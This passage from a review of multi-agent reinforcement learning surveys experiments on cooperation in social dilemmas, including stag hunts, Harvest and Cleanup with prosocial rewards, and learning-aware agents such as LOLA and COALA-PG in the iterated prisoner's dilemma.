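In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2025) call a group of policies fully cooperative if its total reward matches that of agents trained to maximise the total, so they don't have to choose a behaviour to count. Their definition of a social dilemma covers any number of players and has three conditions: an agent that cooperates raises the total reward, every agent is better off defecting in at least one situation, and all prefer universal cooperation to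 universal defection. A measure based on total reward would have shown whether the larger networks' extra firing in Gathering reduced the number of apples the pair collected.

### A stag hunt in which the stag is harder to catch

If the difficulty of a behaviour affects whether agents learn it, making cooperation harder should reduce cooperation even when the network and payoffs stay the same. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) tests this with two agents, a stag and two plants on a five-by-five grid. If both agents reach the stag's square together, each gets 25. An agent that reaches it alone gets −1, and an agent that reaches a plant gets 2. After receiving a reward, an agent stays frozen until the other has received one too, which ends the episode.

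Yasir and colleagues made eight versions of the game. The agents started in fixed or random squares, the stag started in the centre or at random, and the stag either moved towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. They trained pairs of independent learners in five runs per version, each lasting four million steps. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can change it.

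In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, they settled on the plants and earned about 4 between them, when hunting together would have earned 50. The stag moved at random in all three. Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents into the worse outcome, but the number of random elements doesn't predict the results very well. Agents learned to hunt when the stag both started and moved at random, provided their own starting squares were fixed, but not when only the stag's movement was random. Most of the pattern may come from how the stag moves, since one that walks towards the agents is much easier to meet.

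The agents still foraged in all three difficult versions after the experimenters searched for better settings of the learning algorithm and trained for 48 million steps in each version. Agents did better when the experimenters first trained them in a version where plants were worth nothing and each step carried a penalty of 0.5, then restored the original rewards. These agents kept hunting together often enough to earn far more than 2 each.

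Yasir and colleagues had both foraging and hunting policies, so they could estimate empirical payoff matrices by Leibo's method. The table gives the first player's average reward over 5,000 episodes. A hunting policy earns more than a foraging one when the probability of meeting a hunting partner is above the value in the last column, which is calculated from the other figures.

| Starting squares (stag moves at random) | R | P | S | T | Probability needed |
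|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag fixed | 15.29 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 0.14 |
| Agents and stag random | 8.38 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 0.19 |

All three satisfy the inequalities. In the first row, for example, 2R is 30.58 and T + S is 2.51. Greed is strongly negative and fear is about 1.5, which makes the game a stag hunt. The values of R are well below 25, so even the policies labelled cooperative often fail to hunt together. Assuming that agents that don't catch the stag always find a plant, joint hunts occur in roughly 58, 38 and 28 per cent of episodes.

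By the usual test, mutual hunting is the "risk-dominant" outcome, the safer choice for an agent unsure of its partner, although Yasir and colleagues apply that term to mutual foraging. The test, which Geng and colleagues also use, is that cooperation is risk-dominant when R + S is greater than T + P, and here R + S is much greater. A hunting policy does better than a foraging one even if only one partner in five hunts. Doubt about the partner is therefore a weak explanation for the foraging, at least once agents know how to hunt.

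A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single network that controlled both agents and received their combined reward. It had no conflict of interest and no partner to doubt, yet it did poorly in the same three versions. The agents more likely forage because two beginners rarely land on a wandering stag at the same moment, so they find the plants long before they learn that hunting is worthwhile.

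These results fit the idea that agents tend to learn whichever behaviour is easier, but they complicate its account of network size. After the preparatory training, networks of the same kind could hunt together, so they had always had enough capacity but had been unable to find the behaviour by trial and error. A larger network in Wolfpack might have helped because it could represent joint hunting better or because it found joint hunting sooner, and Leibo's experiment can't distinguish the two. Yasir and colleagues didn't vary network size, so they didn't test whether larger networks move beyond foraging without preparatory training.

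### Related experiments from 2026

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the network-size comparison. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also uses Gathering, but language models write the policies, so human text influences them.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) comes closer, though its setup is very different. In it, 900 agents sit on a square lattice, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. One Q-network with a single hidden layer of 96 units controls all the agents. Each agent's input is its own last move and its neighbours' last moves.

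When the agents tried more random actions during training, cooperation collapsed. It stayed low in a later test phase, when the network no longer learned. The collapse was worst where the payoffs most favoured defection, so incentives still mattered. But Weng and Lee could make cooperation more stable without changing the payoffs, either by dividing the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, or by adding network inputs for how far training had progressed and how much the agents were exploring.

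The paper attributes the collapse to the network's internal representations. As exploration increased, the network distinguished less clearly between cooperative and defecting behaviour, and the gap between its value estimates for the two actions shrank. The 900 agents also learned from one pool of experience, so each agent's random moves affected what all the others learned. In Gathering and Wolfpack, every agent had its own network, and a co-player's random moves could affect it only through the game.

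## Cleanup and Harvest: adding other agents' outcomes to the reward

In Harvest and Cleanup, a greedy agent can destroy the apple supply, unlike in Gathering, where apples always grew back and it could only take them from its rival. Harvest and Cleanup also have more players, usually at least five, so one agent's restraint makes little difference. Researchers use these games to test whether prosocial rewards lead agents to cooperate in a social dilemma.

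### Two ways to lose the apples

In Harvest, each apple gives a reward of 1, and new apples grow only near existing ones. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set the chance of regrowth per time step at 0.5 per cent with one apple nearby, 2 per cent with two and 5 per cent with three or more. If there are none nearby, no apples grow back until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch therefore gets a reward of 1 but deprives the whole group of every apple the patch would have produced before the reset.

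In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a separate river is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and each episode begins with too much of it for any apples to grow. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. It earns no reward for cleaning, and the apples go to whichever agents are in the orchard.

Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents have to hold back, and Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which they have to contribute. In both, an agent can also fine another agent by firing a beam, which lowers the target's reward by 50 and the firing agent's by 1.

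### Learning to ruin a commons

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained twelve self-interested agents in an earlier version of Harvest. The agents were independent Q-learners like those in Gathering. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps and carried no fine. An agent training alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for regrowth. The group of twelve went through three phases.

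Until about episode 900, the agents were poor at collecting apples, and the apples stayed plentiful. They learned to head for the densest patches and stopped using the beam, which gained them nothing. Between about episodes 900 and 1,500, they became so good at picking that they stripped the map roughly halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

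After that the group's return recovered and slightly passed its original level, because the agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game rather than to restrain their own picking. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents exhausted the apples much more often.

Capability matters here, because the joint return first collapsed and then recovered as the agents became more skilled, while the reward and the rules stayed the same. Better picking hurt the group until the agents also learned to remove their competitors with the beam. Removing them counts as cooperation in the sense used here, but the agents did it more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the total would have been highest if seven of the twelve had not used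 it.

In another run, only one agent could use the beam. It drove the other eleven out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while they exhausted most of the map. It also earned more than they did. The armed agent had the same kind of reward as the rest, but only it could keep others from taking the apples it left to grow. On maps where walls made territories easier to defend, rewards became more unequal.

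### A penalty for unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues kept the dilemma and changed the agents' rewards. They used a model of human fairness by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which a person dislikes earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislikes earning more. For agent i in a group of N, the adjusted reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

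The sums run over the other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less reward than another agent, and β sets the penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose three agents have rewards of 2, 6 and 10. The middle agent is 4 behind one and 4 ahead of the other, so its adjusted reward is 6 − (5/2 × 4) − (0.05/2 × 4) = 6 − 10 − 0.1 = −4.1. If it fines the leader, its own reward drops to 5 and the leader's to −40, but its adjusted reward rises to 3.8. The middle agent therefore has an incentive to punish the leader.

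In the games, rewards arrive at different moments, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards fade. This makes β stronger than it looks, because an apple counts against its eater for many steps. If β were 0.05 and the totals kept 96 per cent of their value at each step (an invented figure), an agent ahead of everyone else would lose 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 over time for eating an apple worth 1.

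The two kinds of aversion helped in different games:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | Large improvement if all five agents have it | Small improvement |
| Aversion to being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty for being ahead by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Fines don't help much there because they discourage free-riding without making cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, by contrast, a fine can immediately follow an agent's taking too much, but the group lost a large part of its earnings to fines.

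In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reward agents for influencing each other. They report a collective reward of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for Hughes's agents, compared with 89 and 485 for their own agents without a social reward. These numbers come from separate sets of experiments, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the improvement.

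Hughes and colleagues also tried delivering the penalties late, and the benefit disappeared. An agent that eats too many apples normally sees the damage much later, when the damage is hard to connect to its earlier actions. A prompt penalty makes this connection much easier to learn. Inequity aversion therefore helps partly by changing which actions are rewarded and partly by making their consequences easier to learn, so even this change to the reward doesn't cleanly separate the effect of incentives from the effect of capability.

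### Are the agents just doing what they are paid to do?

Some of the results are unsurprising, because agents rewarded for fairness are likely to share. Hughes and colleagues built a small game in which one agent has all the apples and can press a button to send its uneaten ones to another agent. Agents averse to being ahead pressed the button significantly more often than selfishly rewarded ones.

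With a single averse agent in Harvest, the other four agents still earned reward only for themselves, but they took fewer apples because taking too many now led to fines. Changing one agent's reward function thus changed the incentives of all the others. Nothing similar happened in Cleanup, where a selfish agent can live off the work of the others. Cooperation there required most of the group to be averse to being ahead.

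McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the make-up of the group directly. They gave each agent a "social value orientation", a psychologists' term for how someone weighs their own outcomes against other people's. It is a target angle θ*, which the agent compares with the actual division of rewards:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

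Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

An agent that earns 4 while the others average 1 has an angle of 14°, and one that earns the same as the others' average has an angle of 45°. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, and one with a target of 90° is fully altruistic.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average. The table gives the average collective return.

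| Average target | HarvestPatch, uniform | HarvestPatch, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 553 | – | 0 |
| 30° | – | 659 | – | 2 |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 861 | – | 319 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

The 45° groups failed in Cleanup even though McKee and colleagues call these agents prosocial. A likely reason is that the penalty depends only on how the reward is divided. The angle is 45° whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100, so an agent with that target gains nothing extra from raising the whole group's reward.

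The best Cleanup result came from mixed groups averaging 75°, which earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. McKee and colleagues take this as support for diversity, but the lower average target could also explain it, because they tested no uniform population at 75°. They tested both mixed and uniform groups only at an average of 45°, where the mixed groups did slightly better in both games, but by less than the spread between populations. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) also reports that mixed groups did better than uniform ones. Its best average was 15° in Harvest and 75° in Cleanup, so a setting that works in one dilemma may work poorly in another.

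### Who ends up cleaning

A reward function can make cleaning worthwhile for the group without determining which agents do it. Jaques and colleagues trained each agent on its own reward plus a weighted sum of the other agents' rewards. This raised the collective reward in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, however, whenever the group's total reward exceeded 20, at least one agent received zero or negative reward.

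Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, looked at this division of labour with two agents. They made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Their reward combines concern for the other agent with a preference for equality:

u = [α Rₛ^ρ + (1 − α) Rₒ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Rₛ is the agent's own return and Rₒ is the other's. A lower α means more weight on the other agent, and a lower ρ means more concern for equality. In Cleanup, α was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2.

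Suppose two agents divide ten apples. With ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, and an agent with α = 0.3 gets a reward of 7 if the other takes all ten apples but only 5 from an even split. It does best by giving everything away. With ρ = 0.2, giving everything away gives it a reward of about 1.7, while an even split still gives it 5.

| Reward in Cleanup | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Joint reward per step | Equality (1 = equal) |
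|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The second row is the best answer to the objection. Both agents had the same kind of network and received the same reward, yet in every run one cleaned and the other ate. An equality score of 0.06 means the poorer agent got about 3 per cent of the apples. The reward did not determine which agent would be poorer. Presumably one happened to learn to clean first, and the other then had little reason to do so.

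Even the pairs with selfish rewards always included a cleaner. With only one other player, a cleaner can apparently still collect enough apples to make cleaning worthwhile. McKee's selfish groups of five, by contrast, earned almost nothing. The two studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish how much group size matters.

Sharing the work was also more efficient. The altruism-and-fairness agents collected about 60 per cent more reward for each unit of cleaning than the pairs with an averaged reward. The altruism-and-fairness agents compared expected future returns, while the inequity-averse agents compared past rewards, so the preference itself may not account for the whole difference between these two groups. In Harvest, the altruism-and-fairness agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the averaged reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion, but this comparison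 used only one random seed.

### Agents that can't see each other's rewards

All these prosocial rewards require an agent to know exactly how much the others are earning. A simulation can easily provide this information, but outside a simulation an agent usually sees only what others do. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) avoids this problem in Cleanup by using agents' contributions instead of their earnings. Its agents lose reward mainly when their reputation is worse than their peers', and also when their peers contribute much less than they do.

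In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same predictions to estimate the other agents' rewards. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 assumes that another agent also gets 1 for eating an apple. During training, agents can see each other's observations and actions, but not each other's rewards.

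In a five-agent version of Cleanup, this worked about as well as using the true rewards, and the agents shared the work and the apples more evenly. The most productive group, whose agents had access to the true rewards and simply benefited from each other's earnings, collected 1,530 apples. But its two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that combined inequity aversion with estimated rewards, including an estimate of what each agent would earn later, collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each did around a fifth of the cleaning and ate around a fifth of the apples.

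The estimate of later earnings matters because an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned little so far, although it may soon have apples to eat. When Mohamed and colleagues gave inequity-averse agents the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating. But the estimate requires a good view of the game, and it caused cooperation to collapse when each agent could see only the area around itself.

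Harvest was more difficult. With seven agents, those whose reward simply added the others' estimated gains collected twice as much as selfishly rewarded ones. Agents that used the others' true rewards instead of estimates collected still more, though one agent got nearly all of the extra. Hughes's inequity-averse agents, which had done well in the original study, finished with a collective return of −1,935. They nearly stopped harvesting or spent their time fining each other. The number of agents and the learning algorithm both differed from the original study, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that cooperation through fines is fragile.

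Mohamed and colleagues also made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Cleanup, so the predictions were bound to be wrong. Groups using the predictions stayed about as productive as those using the true rewards and shared more evenly. However, no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when the agents knew the true rewards.

### When the payoffs change

A prosocial reward that works at one payoff scale may fail at another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3. In one existing method, agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x. For cooperation to be the better choice whatever the other agent does, x must be at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3, which here means at least 1. If all the payoffs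 become ten times larger, the dilemma is the same, but a token must be worth at least 10.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, uses differences between rewards instead. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one, and both adjust their rewards by that amount. If one agent in the example keeps exploiting the other, the difference is −3 − 0 = −3, so the exploiter ends up with −3 and its victim with 0. Greed and fear both become −2, which removes the dilemma, even if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number.

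The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two coin-collecting games and a twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 runs of each method. When the payoffs stayed fixed, the token method did about as well as DRIVE in the larger games. When the payoffs rose, shrank or fluctuated during training, cooperation under the token method declined in nearly every case. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation, apart from brief dips when the payoffs were near zero.

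Inequity aversion also did badly in these tests, but probably not mainly because the payoffs changed. Altmann and colleagues used the weights from Hughes's study, with β = 0.05. In a single round of their prisoner's dilemma, aversion to being ahead removes greed only if β is greater than (T − R)/(T − S), which is one third. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change that ratio, so β was too low at every scale.

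DRIVE requires agents to report their rewards truthfully, and an agent that sends false replies could lower the reward of a neighbour that has done nothing wrong. The exchange is also part of the training procedure, so the experiments don't show whether self-interested agents would choose it.

### Could selection produce a prosocial reward?

In all these experiments except Perolat's, a designer added something to make cooperation rewarding. Wang and colleagues (2019) ask whether evolution could do this instead, by selecting among agents with different reward functions. Hughes and colleagues had left this question open for inequity aversion. Their results suggest that the question is difficult because agents averse to being ahead were easy to exploit.

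Selection could favor averse agents even if selfish agents earn more within each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a group of four averse agents and one selfish agent, each averse agent earns 200 and the selfish one 300. In a second group of one averse agent and four selfish ones, the averse agent earns 0 and each selfish one 50. Across the two groups, the averse agents average 160 and the selfish ones 100, because most of the averse agents are in the richer group. Aversion therefore spreads if an agent's number of offspring rises with its own return.

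If every group had the same mix of agents, the selfish ones would earn more everywhere and aversion would die out. Selection can therefore favour a prosocial reward without anyone programming it in, but this depends on who plays with whom or on whether whole groups compete, both of which the experimenter decides in a simulation.

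## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: cooperation among agents rewarded only for themselves

Agents can also learn to cooperate when each is rewarded only for its own results. The clearest evidence comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play the game repeatedly. This evidence is also the strongest that capability matters, because changing how the agents learn can turn defection into cooperation while the payoffs stay the same.

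### Why repetition makes cooperation pay

A common version of the game uses the payoffs R = 1, P = 0, S = −1 and T = 2. With these numbers, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

In repeated play, the cooperator may get something back. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q₁ if the agent cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q₀ if it defected. One more act of cooperation then costs the agent 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(q₁ − q₀). With a discount factor of γ, cooperating pays if

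2γ(q₁ − q₀) > 1

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is better than defecting whenever γ is above one half. Against a partner whose moves don't depend on the agent's, q₁ − q₀ is 0 and defecting is always better.

Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players but does not guarantee it. When γ is above one half, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. But two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium. Folk theorems show that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, many of them bad for both players.

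Cooperation also depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If they know which round is last, both defect in it, because defecting then has no later consequences. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings nothing in return, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, but that cooperation becomes feasible when players can't anticipate how long the game will last.

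### Anticipating how a partner learns

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of independent learners on the infinitely repeated game with γ = 0.96. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The pairs learned to defect, even when they could calculate exactly how a small change in policy would affect their return.

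The inequality suggests why. Policies start out random, so on average a partner is no more likely to cooperate after an agent cooperates than after it defects. Each agent's reward therefore rises as it defects more, and once both always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. An independent learner's updates also don't account for how its behaviour changes what the partner learns.

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, adds this effect to the update. Let θ¹ and θ² be the two agents' policy parameters and V¹ and V² their expected returns. An independent learner adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ¹ to increase

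V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∂V²/∂θ²

Here Δθ² is the next learning step the partner would take if it were an independent learner with learning rate η. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that this step depends on θ¹. If the agent responds to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation. A LOLA agent can learn to reciprocate because reciprocity changes what its partner learns.

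Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. The table shows the average return per round for different pairings. Each figure is 2 higher than the one Foerster and colleagues reported, because their payoffs were all 2 lower than those used here. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 1 and mutual defection 0.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
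| Independent learner | Independent learner | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Independent learner | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

An agent with either of the first two kinds of partner does better by switching to LOLA. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a LOLA agent. This assumption is correct in the last row, but both agents there earn less than two ordinary LOLA agents do.

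LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners picked up coins indiscriminately, while about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had direct access to each other's network parameters. When they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent.

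LOLA is inconsistent when both agents use it, because each agent predicts its partner's learning step as if the partner were an independent learner, and that prediction is wrong. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent updates as if it could shape its partner without having to adapt to the partner's shaping.

### Extortion

An agent that can influence its partner's learning may use that influence to bring about an unfair outcome. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Press and Dyson discovered strategies that extort the other player. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* explains that an extorter's long-term payoff rises by χ ≥ 1 for every unit the other player gains.

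With the payoffs used here, an extorter with χ = 2 can cooperate with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and always defect after its partner defects. The long-run average payoffs per round are as follows.

| How often the partner cooperates | Extorter | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

A partner that learns from its own reward will move towards the top row, because a reward of 0.6 is better than none. The extorter then earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Extortion can also work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that, in laboratory experiments where people played against computers, more than half of the extortionate strategies earned a higher average reward than mutual cooperation would have given them.

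When two extorters play each other, each at first cooperates only 80 per cent as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both payoffs approach 0. But either could earn 0.6 by always cooperating. If both are still learning, each therefore has a reason to cooperate more reliably after the other cooperates. As their responses approach those of tit-for-tat, both payoffs can rise to 1.

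In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained learning-aware agents that extorted independent learners. The agents' policies fitted Press and Dyson's formula for extortion far better than random policies did. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

### Learning from a partner's changes

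Meulemans and colleagues' learning rule, COALA-PG, doesn't need access to the partner's parameters. In their version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a learning-aware agent plays a series of 20 ten-round games. If its partner is an independent learner, the partner updates its policy after every game. The learning-aware agent keeps the whole series in memory and updates only at the end, so its experience includes how the partner responded to its earlier play.

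Crediting the right actions is difficult because a partner that learns independently updates from 16 games played in parallel, so one action in one game can slightly change how it plays all of the next 16. COALA-PG therefore counts later rewards from all the parallel games and balances them against the reward from the current one. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game too much weight. Because of this difference in the learning rule, groups trained with COALA-PG cooperated and groups trained with M-FOS defected, even though both used the same neural network and payoffs.

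Even COALA-PG produced cooperation only in mixed groups, where a learning-aware agent met an independent learner three times out of four and another learning-aware agent otherwise. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the independent learners, the remaining agents defected against each other. Learning-aware agents don't update during the series, so none of them saw a partner learn, and none could discover that reciprocity leads a partner to cooperate later.

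When Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA agents anticipate between 1 and 20 of their partner's learning steps, cooperation declined as the number of steps grew. After a few simulated steps, the modeled partner still resembles the real one, which is itself an extorter, but after many it becomes an independent learner that has already given in to extortion. Both agents then try to extort a partner that won't give in. The 20-step policy did extort a newly created independent learner, so unconditional defection doesn't explain the poor results between LOLA agents.

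### Cooperation from a varied set of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents can learn to cooperate without either LOLA's predicted learning steps or the division into fast and slow learners. Their agents play 100 rounds with the payoffs above, and each is rewarded only for its own payoff. Half of an agent's games are against another learning agent, and half are against fixed strategies, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent has to work out what kind of partner it has from the moves so far.

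Each agent is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory of the game from round to round. Weis and colleagues trained agents with either advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm for independent learning, or their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent's network learns to predict the course of the game, including its own moves. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action with the higher estimated return. Neither method used human data, and PPI's first training data came from games between random strategies.

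In ten runs with different random seeds, agents trained by either method converged to cooperation with other learning agents. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages.

**Varied partners teach the agent to adapt.** The first agent was trained only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and switch to the best response within a single game. This is in-context learning, because the agent's behaviour changes with what has happened so far while its weights stay the same.

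The agent learns from the random partners that the right way to play depends on the partner. It doesn't learn cooperation from them directly, because the best response to most of them is probably to defect. If a partner responded only to the agent's last move, with both probabilities drawn at random, q₁ − q₀ would exceed one half in only one case out of eight. This is a rough guide, since the actual partners could respond to both players' last moves.

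**An adaptive agent can be extorted.** Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adjusted its behaviour within each game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by drawing it into unequal cooperation. The extorter earned about 1.25 with A2C and 0.9 with PPI. The PPI extorter took the larger share of the reward but earned slightly less than it would have under full mutual cooperation.

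**Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Within a game, each drew more cooperation from the other, and later weight updates reinforced the change. This led to cooperation with PPI. With A2C, the pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. They attribute this return to defection to unstable training.

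In the full experiment, these stages happen together. A learning agent adapts quickly within each game and slowly through changes to its weights, so it can be extorted and learn to extort during the same training run. Partway through training, agents began each game by trying to extort each other, then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected when their partner played a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate.

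### Two changes that removed cooperation

Weis and colleagues ran two further versions of the experiment. In one, agents trained only against another learning agent, never against fixed strategies. They ended in mutual defection, as Meulemans and colleagues' groups did without independent learners. An agent that meets only one kind of partner has little reason to learn to tell partners apart and adapt to them.

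In the other version, the agents kept the full mix of partners but received a label describing their partner at the start of each game. The label listed a fixed strategy's probabilities of cooperating, or a row of zeros if the partner was a learning agent. The agents in this version also ended in mutual defection.

The second result is more surprising because the only change was to give the agents accurate information. The label probably let an agent choose a response to each fixed strategy and learn a separate way of playing against other learners. The agent then had no need to adapt to another learner during the game, so that learner had nothing to gain by reciprocating. This effectively put the agents in the same situation as in the version without fixed strategies.

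This result is evidence against the idea that better-informed agents generally cooperate more. But these agents had the label throughout training, and an agent that had already learned to cooperate might keep cooperating if it received the label afterwards. Giving the label to only one of the two learners would help show whether cooperation fails because an agent stops adapting or because its partner does.

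Another possible weakness is that the game always lasts 100 rounds, so players who could keep track of the end would have a reason to defect in the last round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds is long enough for their small networks to behave roughly as if the game were endless, so limited capability may be helping to sustain cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned to draw independent learners into cooperating early in a series and to exploit them towards the end. A stronger network in Weis's experiment might learn something similar, and ending the games at random would remove this opportunity.

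### What capability contributed

Agents learned to cooperate when LOLA replaced independent learning and when COALA-PG replaced M-FOS, although the game's payoffs hadn't changed. Greater capability, in the sense of a better way of learning, helped agents reach cooperation without changing their incentive to cooperate. In a single round, an agent still earns 1 more by defecting, however well it predicts its partner's learning. Cooperating earns it more only because the game is repeated and partners respond to what it does.

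The mix of partners matters because it gives an agent a reason to stop always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues found that unconditional defection by everyone is no longer an equilibrium when some partners are independent learners. An agent can earn more by sometimes rewarding an independent learner's cooperation, because the learner then cooperates more. In a group of only learning-aware agents, mutual cooperation would be just as beneficial, but no agent has a comparable incentive to be the first to stop always defecting.

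Weis's random partners affect both incentives and capability, because they influence which behaviour earns reward and also train the agent to adapt. Removing them takes away both effects. The experiment with labels separates the two better, because it kept the same fixed partners and removed only the need to identify them. Its result suggests that the ability to adapt during a game was necessary for cooperation in this set-up.

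The agents' behaviour towards other partners also shows that their cooperation is conditional. The same training that leads them to cooperate with each other leads them to defect against partners that don't reciprocate, and Meulemans and colleagues' agents continued to extort independent learners.

### An agent that estimates its partner's returns

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, take another approach. Their agent observes only its own reward, but it uses its own Q-function to estimate what each action is worth to the partner. It predicts how the partner would respond to an action, then evaluates the result with the two players' roles exchanged. The cooperative version of the agent adds this estimate to its own value:

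Q꜀(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂, a)

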